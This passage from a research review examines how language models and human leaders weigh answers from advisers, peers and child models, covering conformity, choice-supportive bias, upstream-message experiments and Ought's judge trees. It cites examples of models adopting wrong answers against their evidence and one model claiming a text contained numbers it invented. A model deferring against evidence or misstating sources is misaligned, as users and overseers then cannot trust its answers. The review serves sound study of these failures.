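| Gemma 3 12B | 39.2% | 85.0% | 2.58 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.2% | 73.8% | 3.40 times |
| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 87.9% | 2.44 times |
| o1-preview | 36.2% | 81.8% | Not measurable |

All four rows show responses to opposing advice. GPT-4o and o1-preview answered a harder version of the questions, which kept their accuracy close to Gemma's. Unlike the other models, GPT-4o gave way almost as often when it could see its first answer as when that answer was hidden. It did show the choice-supportive bias without advice, changing 35.2% of its hidden answers and only 0.7% of its visible ones, but opposing advice overwhelmed this bias. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, did not follow advice well enough to analyse. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the size of each error may differ in current ones.

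Further tests on Gemma narrowed down the cause of the bias. To check whether the model was just copying its earlier answer, Kumaran and colleagues gave it the easy task of picking the even number out of two, then replaced its visible answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it was shown its own correct answer. To check whether text in the prompt was outweighing trained knowledge, they also tried invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt. The bias was about as large as before.

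The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different language model. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Like the people in Trouche and colleagues' experiments, Gemma favoured an answer because it was presented as its own.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the overreaction to opposing advice may come from training on human ratings, which can teach models to defer to users. But deference alone should also make a model overreact to agreement, and Gemma did not overreact to it.

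In a tree, the designer decides whether a parent writes a draft before its children reply and whether the draft stays in its prompt. These results suggest that some parents could keep wrong answers if the draft stays in and give up right ones if it is removed, even when the parent's knowledge and the child's answer are the same. One difference is that Gemma was told its adviser's accuracy with every question, and a parent rarely has such a number.

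### Why the human and model figures cannot be compared

People moved 39% of the way towards advice on average, and Gemma changed 39.2% of its visible answers when advice opposed them. The similarity is a coincidence, because the first figure is the size of a shift and the second is how often answers changed.

Weight of advice can be measured only when answers lie on a scale, as when a judge can pick a year between 1830 and 1905. A parent choosing between Laika and Albert II has no intermediate answer to give, and neither did Gemma when it had two latitudes to choose from. Bailey and colleagues covered only numerical estimates, so their results do not show how often people would abandon a name or a yes-or-no answer.

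The same average weight can also come from very different behaviour. The average is 0.3 whether ten judges each move 30% of the way towards the advice, or three adopt it completely and seven ignore it. On a question with two options, the first group might not change any answers, while the second would change three.

A change-of-answer rate has the opposite weakness, since it records only whether confidence crossed a threshold. A model whose confidence in its answer falls from 0.95 to 0.55 has responded strongly to advice but keeps its answer, while a fall from 0.55 to 0.45 counts as a change even though the model has hardly responded. The rate therefore depends on how confident the model was at the start and how hard the questions were. It may also include changes that the advice did not cause, whereas a judge who ignores advice has a weight of exactly 0. GPT-4o, for example, changed 35.2%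 of its hidden answers when it received no advice.

Studies of people and of models also use different standards to judge responses to advice. People move less than halfway towards an adviser of similar ability, which researchers describe as discounting the advice. Kumaran and colleagues say that Gemma overreacts, because its confidence moves further than Bayes' rule allows. Both claims can be true, but they do not show that models defer more than people do. To test that, an experimenter would need to give people and models the same questions and advisers, and measure their confidence before and after the advice.

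### Experts, friends and other models

Models, like people, respond to how an adviser is described. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, reasoning and ethics to Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. Each prompt said that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer came without reasons and was right half the time for each type of adviser.

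| Type of question | Gave the wrong answer of nine experts | Gave the wrong answer of nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Ethics | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about as much influence as other language models. These percentages overstate the harm, because on a yes-or-no question, a model that would have been wrong without advice always gives the same answer as a wrong adviser. On reading comprehension, the models were wrong 10% to 12% of the time without advice. Wrong answers from nine language models therefore added only about 5 percentage points of error, and those from nine experts added about 25.

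Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how far the advice shifted Llama's log odds, the quantity that the best voting rule adds up. On reading questions where the advice was wrong, nine experts shifted them by 7.97, nine language models by 3.70 and nine friends by 2.31. These shifts would be justified if the nine advisers were independent and each expert were right 71% of the time, each language model 60% and each friend 56%. Llama's raw probabilities may exaggerate its confidence, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that it gave a single adviser of any kind quite modest weight.

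When one human and one language model gave opposite answers, the models being tested changed their own answer in only 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the questions and how the prompt described the human. When they did change, they moved towards the human's answer 81% to 95% of the time if the prompt called that person an expert, but only 28% to 40% of the time if it called them a friend. They therefore switched to the other language model's answer less often than to an expert's but more often than to a friend's.

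Giving an expert more weight makes sense if the label is true, but in this experiment the label was uninformative, and the models could not detect that. In a tree, introducing a child as "a domain expert" may make the parent defer to it more often even if the child is no more accurate. Presenting the child's answer as a retrieved document carries the same risk.

### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

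A parent that gives way to advice might still gain if it gave way more often to right answers than to wrong ones. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found that small open models gave way more often to wrong answers. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, read short messages from six simulated peers, such as "I go with (B)", and then answered again with its first answer still in view. The 2,500 questions covered logic, science, common misconceptions and other subjects.

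In the comparison condition, where the peers disagreed, the models replaced 15.6% of their right answers with wrong ones. This rose to 62.9% when all six peers agreed on a wrong answer. The models corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers when the peers disagreed and 51.5% when all six gave the right answer. Agreement on a wrong answer therefore raised the rate at which models abandoned right answers by 47 percentage points, while agreement on the right answer raised the correction rate by only 19 points.

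Part of that contrast comes from the design. In the comparison condition, three of the six peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer already had the most support. Going from there to six right peers is a smaller change than going to six wrong ones. Comparing the two unanimous conditions avoids this problem. In the terms used for trees, the first column below is a harmful adoption rate and the second is a helpful correction rate.

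| Model | Lost a right answer when all peers were wrong | Corrected a wrong answer when all peers were right | Discrimination (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.5% | 98.2% | 3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 5.0% | −13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6% | 59.0% | −21 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 39.9% | −21 |
| All four | 62.9% | 51.5% | −11 |

The gap is smaller this way, but three of the four models were still easier to mislead than to correct. Qwen almost always followed a unanimous group, while Gemma almost never did. Mistral's figures partly reflect unstable answers, since it changed 44% of its answers even when all six peers said they were unsure.

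Qu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the questions a model initially got wrong are probably harder than those it got right, so the two sets are not directly comparable. The second is that an answer given without reasoning may be enough to make a model less confident in a correct answer, but not enough to show why a different answer is right. Following six unanimous peers is not in itself a mistake if they are fairly reliable and their errors are independent, but the models had no information about either condition.

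When all six peers agreed on a wrong option, models that had already given a different wrong answer also switched to it 56.8% of the time. In a tree, this would make scattered mistakes, which a worker higher up might notice, look like agreement. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) likewise found that when models changed their answers under pressure from a unanimous group, they mostly chose the group's answer.

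Job titles had less effect than agreement. When the peers disagreed, giving one of them a title such as "team leader" raised the share of right answers lost from 15.6% to 20.6%. Qu and colleagues also increased the number of titled peers from one to five and found that models switched to those peers' answer about 30 percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong. But the untitled peers always gave the opposite answer, so each added title also moved a vote to the titled peers' side, and the 30 points measure the combined effect of titles and numbers. This may be why titles seem weaker here than the expert label did in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiments, where every member of a group shared one label.

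Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Conformity in Large Language Models* that models go along with a majority more often when they are less certain of their own answer, as they should. All the models they tested conformed to some degree, whether their first answer was right or wrong, and the majority had more influence when its messages sounded more natural.

Attempts to reduce conformity tend to reduce useful corrections too. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* measured how often models kept right answers when peers were wrong and how often they accepted right answers from peers after a mistake. The remedies it tested improved one at the expense of the other. Qu and colleagues asked models to reconsider after reading the peers' answers. The models then abandoned 41.2% of their right answers when peers were unanimously wrong,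 down from 63.9%, but corrected only 33.4% of their wrong answers when peers were unanimously right, down from 52.7%. The extra step mainly made the models return to their first answers.

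## Do language models keep a correct answer when another model passes them a wrong one?

The peers in those experiments mostly sent bare answers, which the models could judge only from memory. A parent in an automated system may have more information, such as its child's reasoning and some documents of its own. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such information is enough for a model to keep a correct answer. It is the closest experiment so far to a controlled test of a parent that receives a wrong answer from its child.

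### One model drafts and another decides

In each trial, one model (the sender) answered a question and wrote out its reasoning, and a second model (the receiver) gave the final answer. The sender was usually GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The receivers were GPT-4o mini itself, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus.

The 750 questions came from five collections. HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA contain questions whose answers depend on facts from several passages, DROP tests reading comprehension, and BIRD requires a database query. The sender made enough errors of its own that Gong and colleagues did not have to plant any. Its error rate ranged from 13% to 61% across the collections.

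The researchers kept the receiver's own evidence fixed, either the relevant passages or a description of the database, and changed only the message. They hid the message by replacing it with "N/A", showed it as written, or had another model rewrite it to reverse its conclusion, so that a right answer became wrong or a wrong one became right. They also compared hidden and shown messages without the evidence. They counted a receiver as able to answer a question alone if it was right in at least two of three runs with the evidence and no message.

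### What the receivers lost and gained

When the receivers had no evidence, they depended on the sender, and its message raised their accuracy by 11 to 76 percentage points. When they had evidence, the message changed their accuracy by an average of −0.6 points (95% interval −4.1 to 3.3).

This average is close to zero because losses and gains nearly cancelled out. Across all five receivers and five collections, the receiver could answer correctly alone in 2,667 cases, but gave a wrong answer after seeing the message in 297 of them (11.1%). The worst result was Kimi K2.6's on the database questions, where it lost 24 of 75 right answers (32%).

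The table adds up the results for four collections, leaving out DROP. The sender was right on 56% of these questions.

| Receiver | Accuracy alone | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Net change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 43 of 361 (12%) | 74 of 269 (28%) | +4.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 62% | 50 of 388 (13%) | 72 of 242 (30%) | +3.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72% | 76 of 455 (17%) | 27 of 175 (15%) | −7.8 |
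| GLM-5 | 77% | 54 of 483 (11%) | 12 of 147 (8%) | −6.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 79% | 51 of 497 (10%) | 17 of 133 (13%) | −5.4 |

GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek each ended up more accurate than either it or the sender was alone, so they must have used the messages somewhat selectively or learned something from the reasoning. The three stronger receivers would have been more accurate if they had ignored every message. They may have been unable to ignore the messages or have overestimated the sender's accuracy, which Gong and colleagues did not tell them.

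A better sender changes the net effect of the messages. When GPT-5.4 became the sender on MuSiQue, where it was right 67% of the time, its messages raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 29 points.

The 11.1% is lower than the harmful adoption rate because it includes questions the sender got right, where its message could do little harm. The sender got wrong 17 database questions that GPT-4o mini could answer alone, and GPT-4o mini got 11 of them wrong after reading the message. In a separate test on HotpotQA, the same happened on 17 of 64 questions. These samples are small, but they suggest that a wrong message is much more harmful than the overall figure implies.

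### Following the conclusion

Gong and colleagues examined 82 cases in which a receiver had switched away from a right answer, and in 77 of them (94%) it had adopted the sender's wrong answer. If the messages had only confused the receivers and made them worse at the task, their new wrong answers would often have differed from the sender's. The researchers estimate that about 20% would match by chance if each question had five plausible wrong answers. Real errors cluster on common mistakes, so the true chance rate could be higher, but it is probably far below 94%.

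The results with reversed messages are more convincing because the question and the receiver's evidence stayed the same. On HotpotQA questions the sender had answered correctly, accuracy was 91% without a message, 96% with the original message and 57% with the reversed one. On questions the sender had answered wrongly, accuracy was 57% without a message, 37% with the original and 67% with the corrected one. Every receiver tested this way showed the same pattern on the three multi-passage collections.

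Reversing a conclusion also meant rewriting much of the reasoning. In a further test, the researchers changed only the final answer of a correct argument and at most one sentence that stated it. GPT-4o mini lost 12 of 48 right answers on MuSiQue and 9 of 81 on HotpotQA, and DeepSeek's losses were similar. Kimi lost only 5 of 132 across the two collections. On the database questions, the three receivers lost one right answer out of 113.

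A wrong conclusion can mislead some models even when the reasoning before it supports a different answer, as Garcia found with school mathematics. But it does much more damage when the reasoning supports it. Sending a child's reasoning to its parent will therefore expose careless slips better than coherent mistakes.

### Labels, timing and second attempts

Gong and colleagues tested whether models follow the sender out of deference to a teammate by giving three receivers the same wrong messages under different labels. The table shows how often each receiver lost a right answer on HotpotQA.

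| What the receiver saw | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek V3.2 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| A draft from a teammate | 26.6% | 15.6% | 4.3% |
| A draft from an unverified tool | 25.0% | 12.5% | 4.3% |
| An analysis with no named source | 28.1% | 15.6% | 8.6% |
| A teammate's draft, with an instruction that the evidence takes precedence | 25.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% |

None of the differences between the four kinds of message was statistically significant. Each figure is based on only 64 to 70 questions, so the test could have missed a modest effect, especially for Kimi. The result seems to conflict with Bajaj and Tiganj's finding that models follow experts more than friends. But the advisers in that study gave no reasons, so models had little besides the label to judge reliability by, and Gong and colleagues did not test the label "expert".

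The instruction to put the evidence first made little difference. A warning was no more effective on the database questions, where the prompt already told every receiver that the draft might be wrong and to correct it if necessary. The receivers still lost between 17% and 32% of their right answers.

Some of the other prompts may have encouraged copying. On HotpotQA, the main prompt told the receiver to review "your answer" and otherwise repeat "your original answer", although the receiver had not yet answered and could see only the sender's answer. The prompts for three other collections called the sender's answer the "Initial Answer" without saying whose it was. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma tended to keep answers presented as its own, so this wording could have made receivers more likely to keep the sender's answer. It cannot explain the losses on the database questions,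 where the prompt attributed the draft to another agent.

Gong and colleagues tested whether receivers resist wrong messages better when they first answer from the evidence alone. They did not, though they still benefited from right messages. However, the researchers recorded the first answer outside the conversation and then used the usual prompt, so the receiver may not have seen its own answer. Gemma abandoned its first answer far more often when that answer was hidden, so a parent that keeps its draft answer in the prompt might resist wrong answers better.

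Finally, a model may change its answer just because it is asked to look again. In another test, three receivers went through the same two-step review with either the message or a placeholder. On HotpotQA questions where the sender was wrong, 47 answers were right with the placeholder but wrong with the message, and only 5 were the reverse. A second look alone therefore explains few of the losses.

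### Citing the evidence and following the sender

Asking receivers to reason step by step, which should make them consult their evidence, did not consistently change how often they gave way to the sender. On HotpotQA, the rate at which they accepted the sender's natural mistakes changed by no more than two percentage points for three of the four models tested. For GPT-5.4, it rose from 15% to 32%, although this increase was not statistically significant. On MuSiQue, Kimi gave way on 10 of 11 questions without step-by-step reasoning and on 5 of 11 with it.

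The same prompt worked much better against errors that the researchers had inserted. On HotpotQA, it cut the rate from 45% to 9% for DeepSeek and from 15% to 1% for Kimi. An inserted error may clash with the text around it, whereas a model's own mistake usually follows from its reasoning. Experiments with inserted errors could therefore make step-by-step reasoning look more effective than it would be in a working tree.

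When GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 adopted the sender's wrong answer, they usually wrote no real reasoning, even though the prompt asked for it. When DeepSeek and Kimi did so, they almost always cited the relevant evidence first. One question asked when the football club Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa. The passages listed a league win in March 2005 and a cup win in December 2010, and DeepSeek correctly chose 2010 when it answered alone. After the sender answered 2005, DeepSeek quoted only the league win and called it the most recent.

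Another question asked which of two film directors was from the United States. According to the passages, Wayne Wang was a Hong Kong-born American and W. D. Richter was born in Connecticut. Without its teammate's message, DeepSeek answered "Richter". With the message, it remarked that its teammate "oddly picks" Wang, then chose Wang too, "for consistency". This is flagged adoption, while the football answer above is silent adoption. The share of each is unknown because the people who classified the reasoning could not reliably agree about in which responses the model had recognised the conflict.

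### Wrong answers with useful working

A message with a wrong conclusion can still help the receiver. As the sender on MuSiQue, Kimi K2.6 got 87 questions wrong. Its messages lowered the receiver's accuracy by 23 points on the 18 of these that the receiver could answer alone, but raised it by 19 points on the other 69. The wrong messages helped on 22 questions in all, and in 86% of those the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning. Kimi had looked up the right facts but drawn the wrong conclusion, and the receiver made better use of the facts.

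A tree that returns only answers would lose this benefit, but it would also keep faulty reasoning away from the parent. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) treats this as an advantage of discarding the child's working, but acknowledges that a wrong answer can still spread upwards. Isolation can also help in training. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models that saw all the working could learn shortcuts, such as copying an earlier value that happened to match the final answer in training, and failed on problems only modestly longer than those they had trained on. Models that solved each subproblem separately and passed back only the answer remained accurate on much longer problems. This is a good reason to hide irrelevant working from a model that is learning a task, but hiding it leaves a parent with less to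 check when a child is wrong.

### How a tree differs

Gong and colleagues studied two models working on the same question, whereas in a tree a child answers a smaller question, and its parent may have no answer of its own to compare with the child's. They also tried a chain of three models on 30 questions. The last model credited the earlier message for its answer in 7 of 16 cases, but this pilot is too small to show how errors spread through a larger system.

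Their receivers also had ideal evidence, which included every passage needed for the answer, so they could check the message against that evidence. A parent that remembers Laika must compare the child's answer with its own memory. A parent with only its memory might accept a wrong answer more often, since it has nothing to reread.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* gives some idea of how often models give up a correct answer, because its 23 models answered from memory. One peer with a wrong answer reversed 11.2% of their right answers on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and four such peers reversed 22.8%. On two harder collections, one wrong peer reversed 36.5% and 42.5%. Part of this increase may be reasonable, if the models were less sure of those answers.

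### A right answer to the wrong question

A child can also mislead its parent by answering a question that the parent did not ask. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, created this problem with software tools in place of children. Models answered questions about weather, calendars, medical records and shopping by calling simulated tools. After a model wrote its first call, Gurram's program secretly changed one detail before the tool ran. A request for the weather in London might become one for Manchester, so the tool would return a correct result for the wrong city. The model could discover the change only from the result.

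Gurram ran the same tasks with and without the change, for 1,085 pairs of runs across seven models. Of the 516 tasks that the models completed correctly without the change, 286 (55.4%) went wrong with it. Among the 277 of these tasks where the altered call ran and no call failed for a technical reason, 186 (67%) went wrong. Not all of these failures came from the change, since models can succeed in one run and fail in the next, and another 47 tasks went wrong only in the unaltered run. Overall, the error rate rose from 52.4% without the change to 74.5% with it.

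In 157 of the 286 failures, the model never repeated the call with the correct detail. In most of these 157, its final answer also contained values that the correct result did not support. The models also failed in other ways, such as refusing the task or leaving it incomplete.

The models failed to notice, or failed to act on, a mismatch between their request and the reply. This differs from the weakness that Gong and colleagues measured, because the models had no prior belief about simulated weather and so had no right answer to abandon. A parent can catch such a mismatch without knowing the subject if the reply names the city. A tree could therefore require each child to repeat the question it answered, so that its parent can compare it with the question it asked.

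Two models rarely used the tools, so altering their calls had little apparent effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, and its error rate was about 95% with or without the change. A parent in a decomposition tree would look equally robust if it never used its children. Most of the other models were from 2023 to early 2025, and Gurram's software did not tell them exactly how to format a call, so the results may not carry over to newer systems.

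### Models that call themselves

Recursive language models are closer to a real tree. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a long text is stored in a programming environment, and the root model writes code to search the text, split it up and send the pieces to other models with questions. The code stores the replies, and the root sees only a shortened printout of them. The root can therefore use hundreds of child answers without reading most of them. Its code accepts every answer, because it counts or combines whatever comes back.

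Zhang and colleagues describe four runs in detail. In two of them, the root accepted its children's answers and was correct. In one, Qwen3-Coder had child models sort general-knowledge questions by type, then counted the results to find which type was more common. In the other, GPT-5 sent parts of a software project to its children, then gave their findings to one more child and returned that child's choice.

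In the third run, the root model, GPT-5, had to search 1,000 documents for the winner of a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a stew. It found a promising article by keyword, and a child model read the article and named Maria Dalmacio. The root then made two more calls, and both supported the name, which was correct. But the first call asked the same kind of model similar questions about the same article, and the second only shortened the full name the first had returned. These checks could catch a careless misreading, but they offered little protection if the article was wrong or if the model tended to misread it in the same way.

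In the fourth run, Qwen3-Coder had to list pairs of users who had asked certain types of questions. Its children classified the questions, and its code assembled a list from their answers. The root then checked the list and started again with new calls, several times over. It finally wrote its own answer instead of using the stored list, and that answer was wrong. This looks like a harmful override, but distrust may not have been the cause, because the model had earlier tried to submit its stored list and the system did not accept it.

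*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models manage helper models, lists waiting for a helper and then ignoring its reply as a common failure. Ignoring the reply was a failure in Qwen3-Coder's case, but it would be a success if the reply were wrong, so a grader needs to know whether the reply was right. Zhang and colleagues chose their four runs as illustrations and did not count how often roots accept, recheck or discard an answer.

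One prompt, tested on long reasoning problems, told the root model how far to trust its children. It described the child model as a genius-level reasoner and told GPT-5.2, at the root, not to solve anything itself. It also required GPT-5.2 to verify each answer before using it in another subproblem, either by asking again in different words and accepting the answer only if both replies agreed, or by checking that features such as the sign and units were plausible. GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone, 50.6% as a recursive model and 65.6% with this prompt.

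The prompt also explained in detail how to split up the problems, so the improvement may have had little to do with trust or checking.

### Checking too much and forgetting the text

Models can also check answers too much. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated some of these experiments with DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, and let the child models make calls of their own. In one run with this extra level, DeepSeek spent more than 12 minutes on a question about which of two labels was more common, writing out long derivations and repeatedly making new calls to verify answers it had already extracted.

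In another run, the task was to find a "magic number" hidden in a long text. DeepSeek answered from its own knowledge instead of the text. It returned 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, and claimed that the text mentioned them. These are the magic numbers of nuclear physics and are unrelated to the hidden number.

The final output doesn't show which worker made the mistake. If a child supplied the physics numbers, the root adopted a wrong answer that it could have checked against the text. If the root supplied them, it either ignored its children's answers or didn't send them the right questions. A designer would need to know which happened, because making the root more sceptical of its children's answers would help in the first case but could make the second worse.

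DeepSeek found the hidden number every time without recursion, 85% of the time with one level of calls, and 70% of the time with two. Average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. Wang used only 20 questions per condition and ran each once. Many failures were unrelated to trust, such as when a model returned a line of program code instead of its answer.

### Larger and newer models

Larger models seem to resist wrong answers better. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models read the answers of seven peers. When all seven gave the same wrong answer, models with up to 4 billion parameters followed them 27.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% for models with at least 27 billion. Each dissenting peer made the large models less likely to follow the wrong answer, but the small models barely changed until the dissenters were close to a majority. A small parent model may therefore follow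 several children that share a mistake even when another child gets the answer right.

Gong and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern. GPT-4o mini had 17 right answers on database questions that the sender got wrong, and it lost 11 of them, a harmful adoption rate of 65%. Qwen3.6-Plus could answer 96 of the 150 questions alone and the sender was right on 58, so Qwen was right on at least 38 that the sender missed. It lost 16 right answers in total, so its harmful adoption rate was at most 42%.

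These experiments do not include the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model that Gong and colleagues tested as a receiver, still answered wrongly after 15% of the sender's natural mistakes on HotpotQA questions that it could answer alone. A stronger parent may resist each wrong answer better, but it also has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones for a child to correct. This is how Qwen3.6-Plus, the most accurate receiver in the experiment, could lose the smallest share of its right answers and still be less accurate with the messages than without them.

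## How have people in hierarchies and decomposition trees treated answers from below?

Managers and commanders are in the same position as a parent in a decomposition tree when they make decisions based on recommendations from their staff. Psychologists have studied this in small laboratory teams since the 1980s. Unlike the judges in most advice experiments, the leaders of these teams hear from several people at once, each of whom has information that the leader mostly lacks.

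### Leaders and their experts

In *Use of experts in complex decision making*, Brehmer and Hagafors (1986) had leaders make decisions with the help of experts, each of whom interpreted part of the evidence. Smith (1998) describes the results in *Incorporating Feedback Into the Military Decisionmaking Process to Improve Decisionmaking Performance*. When the experts were equally good, leaders correctly weighted them equally. When one expert was less competent or had less informative evidence, leaders gave that expert less weight, but still too much. They showed no sign of going back to the evidence themselves.

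This error lay in how the leaders divided weight among their experts, so it differs from egocentric discounting. A parent could make both errors at once if it trusted its children too little overall but trusted the worst of them too much.

In *Multilevel Theory of Team Decision Making*, Hollenbeck, Ilgen and colleagues (1995) proposed a theory of teams in which subordinates make recommendations to a leader, and tested it in two studies with 492 students. According to the theory, a team's accuracy depends mainly on how much of the relevant information its members have, how well the subordinates' recommendations predict the right decision, and how well the leader weights those recommendations. They call the last of these hierarchical sensitivity.

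*Computer-Mediated versus Face-to-Face Communication in Hierarchical Team Decision Making* (Hedlund, 1993), a thesis, applied the theory to 63 teams. In each team, a leader on a simulated aircraft carrier and three subordinates judged how dangerous each of 28 approaching aircraft was. The correct judgement depended on nine features, such as speed, altitude and direction, and on rules for combining them. For example, a fast aircraft was a threat only if it was heading towards the team. Each subordinate could measure only some of the features and knew only some of the rules, so they had to ask one another for the rest. Each then sent the leader a recommendation on a seven-point scale from "ignore" to "defend". The leader made the final decision, and the team then learned how far off that decision was.

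Hedlund calculated hierarchical sensitivity from two regressions, which find the weights that best predict one set of numbers from others. One gives the weight a that each subordinate's recommendations deserve as predictors of the correct decision. The other gives the weight b that they have as predictors of the leader's decision. For three subordinates:

hierarchical sensitivity = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃|) / 3

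Suppose the subordinates deserve weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the leader's decisions reflect weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the score is 0.13. Despite the name, a lower score is better, and a perfect leader scores 0.

### How much a leader's weighting matters

In Hedlund's teams, differences in how much the members knew accounted for 16% of the variation in accuracy, the quality of the recommendations for 11%, and hierarchical sensitivity for 10%. The interaction between the last two accounted for 6%, bringing the total to 43%. Hollenbeck, Ilgen and colleagues (1998) tested 95 teams in *Extending the multilevel theory of team decision making*, and the theory's variables accounted for over half of the variation.

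About half of Hedlund's teams talked face to face, and the others sat apart and typed messages. Leaders who typed weighted their subordinates better, with an average score of 0.13 against 0.22 (lower is better). But the teams that talked shared far more information about each aircraft, their members made better recommendations, and their final decisions were more accurate. In these teams, at least, a leader's better weighting did not make up for subordinates who knew less. A decomposition tree is more like the typed condition, since its workers exchange short written messages.

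The 10% probably overstates the effect of weighting. Hedlund calculated both hierarchical sensitivity and team accuracy by comparing the leader's decisions with the correct ones, so some of the link between them is built in. The sensitivity score also doesn't distinguish a leader who trusts the right people from one who knows the subject. A leader who ignored every recommendation but worked out the right answer each time would score a perfect 0, because the two regressions would be identical.

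Experiments that change what leaders are told give better evidence. In a 1998 experiment by Hollenbeck and colleagues, teams given feedback on the theory's variables made more accurate decisions than teams that learned only the outcomes. Smith reports that the feedback helped mainly by improving hierarchical sensitivity, which had not improved with experience alone. A leader who learns only that a decision was wrong still doesn't know which subordinate to trust less next time. A parent in a tree would have the same problem if it learned only whether the answer at the root was right.

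*Antecedents of Leader Utilization of Staff Input in Decision-Making Teams* (1999) studied 84 leaders, who each made 63 decisions. Leaders who saw their subordinates' past accuracy weighted their input more accurately. Information about the subordinates' confidence also affected the weights, but did not make them more accurate. Experience helped in this study, contrary to the 1998 result, so it is unclear whether leaders can learn whom to trust through practice alone.

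*Accuracy Decomposition and Team Decision-Making* (1998) later tested the theory with 105 teams and found that it held whether or not subordinates were highly specialised, but not for every component of accuracy. In *Effects of Individual Differences on the Performance of Hierarchical Decision-Making Teams*, the accuracy of 51 teams depended on the ability and conscientiousness of both the leader and the staff. *A proposed improvement to the multilevel theory for hierarchical decision-making teams* (Kang, 2010) reduced the theory to two variables, the quality of the members' recommendations and hierarchical sensitivity.

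These teams resemble a tree with one parent and three children. But their leaders had little information of their own, and the researchers did not record what each leader would have decided without the recommendations. The results therefore show how leaders divide trust among subordinates, but not how often leaders give up a right answer of their own or reject a better one from a subordinate.

### Judges who could not read the text

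Ought's experiments, which involved more than 60 people, came closer to a full decomposition tree. Ought first had participants split tasks into parts and do the parts, but by 2019 it had switched to having them evaluate the work of experts.

In the 2019 design, a person called the judge had to answer a question about a music review, such as what its author thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, so never the whole review. Two experts who had read all of it each proposed an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a plausible wrong answer.

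The judge could ask up to six more questions before choosing. Both experts answered each question, and a different judge with the same reading limit decided which answer was honest. That judge could also ask questions, and so on until a judge at the bottom of the tree chose without asking any. Neither expert could misquote the review or lie about where a quote came from, so every judge had some text that was certain to be genuine.

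A judge in this position cannot defer to whoever has read more, because both experts have read everything and they disagree. The judge also cannot override them from memory. The reply from below is another judge's verdict on the experts, and that judge has seen no more of the review at once than the judge who asked. In an ordinary tree, a parent usually gets a single answer from a child that is trying to help, and may have no disagreement to warn it that the answer could be wrong. People who are sceptical when they expect a liar may be much less sceptical of an honest child that makes mistakes.

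### The film-review experiment

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought replaced the questioning with ready-made arguments about reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The same expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false, and a second expert chose quotes from the review to rebut it. Each argument, or claim tree, came in three versions:

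- at depth 0, judges saw only the claim;
- at depth 1, they saw the claim with short quotes for and against it;
- at depth 2, subclaims supported the claim, quotes supported each subclaim, and further quotes rebutted the steps.

At depth 2, each judge saw a single step and rated how likely its claim was to be true, from 0% to 100%. Some judges saw a subclaim with its quotes. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims, and Ought told them to assume that all the subclaims were true.

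At least four people rated each step. Ought combined their ratings into one number and compared it with a pass mark. A tree passed only if every step passed; otherwise, the method classified the main claim as false.

The analysis covers 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Ought collected 2,722 judgements: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2. At depth 2, the trees had 207 steps in all. In the table, precision is the share of claims the method called true that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that it called true.

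| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 55% | 100% | 8% |
| Depth 1 | 65% | 82% | 36% |
| Depth 2 | 69% | 91% | 42% |

Calling every claim false would have given an accuracy of about 51%. The perfect precision at depth 0 means little, because the method called only two claims true. Judges at that depth had nothing to base a judgment on, and when they had to guess, they got 20 of 51 claims right.

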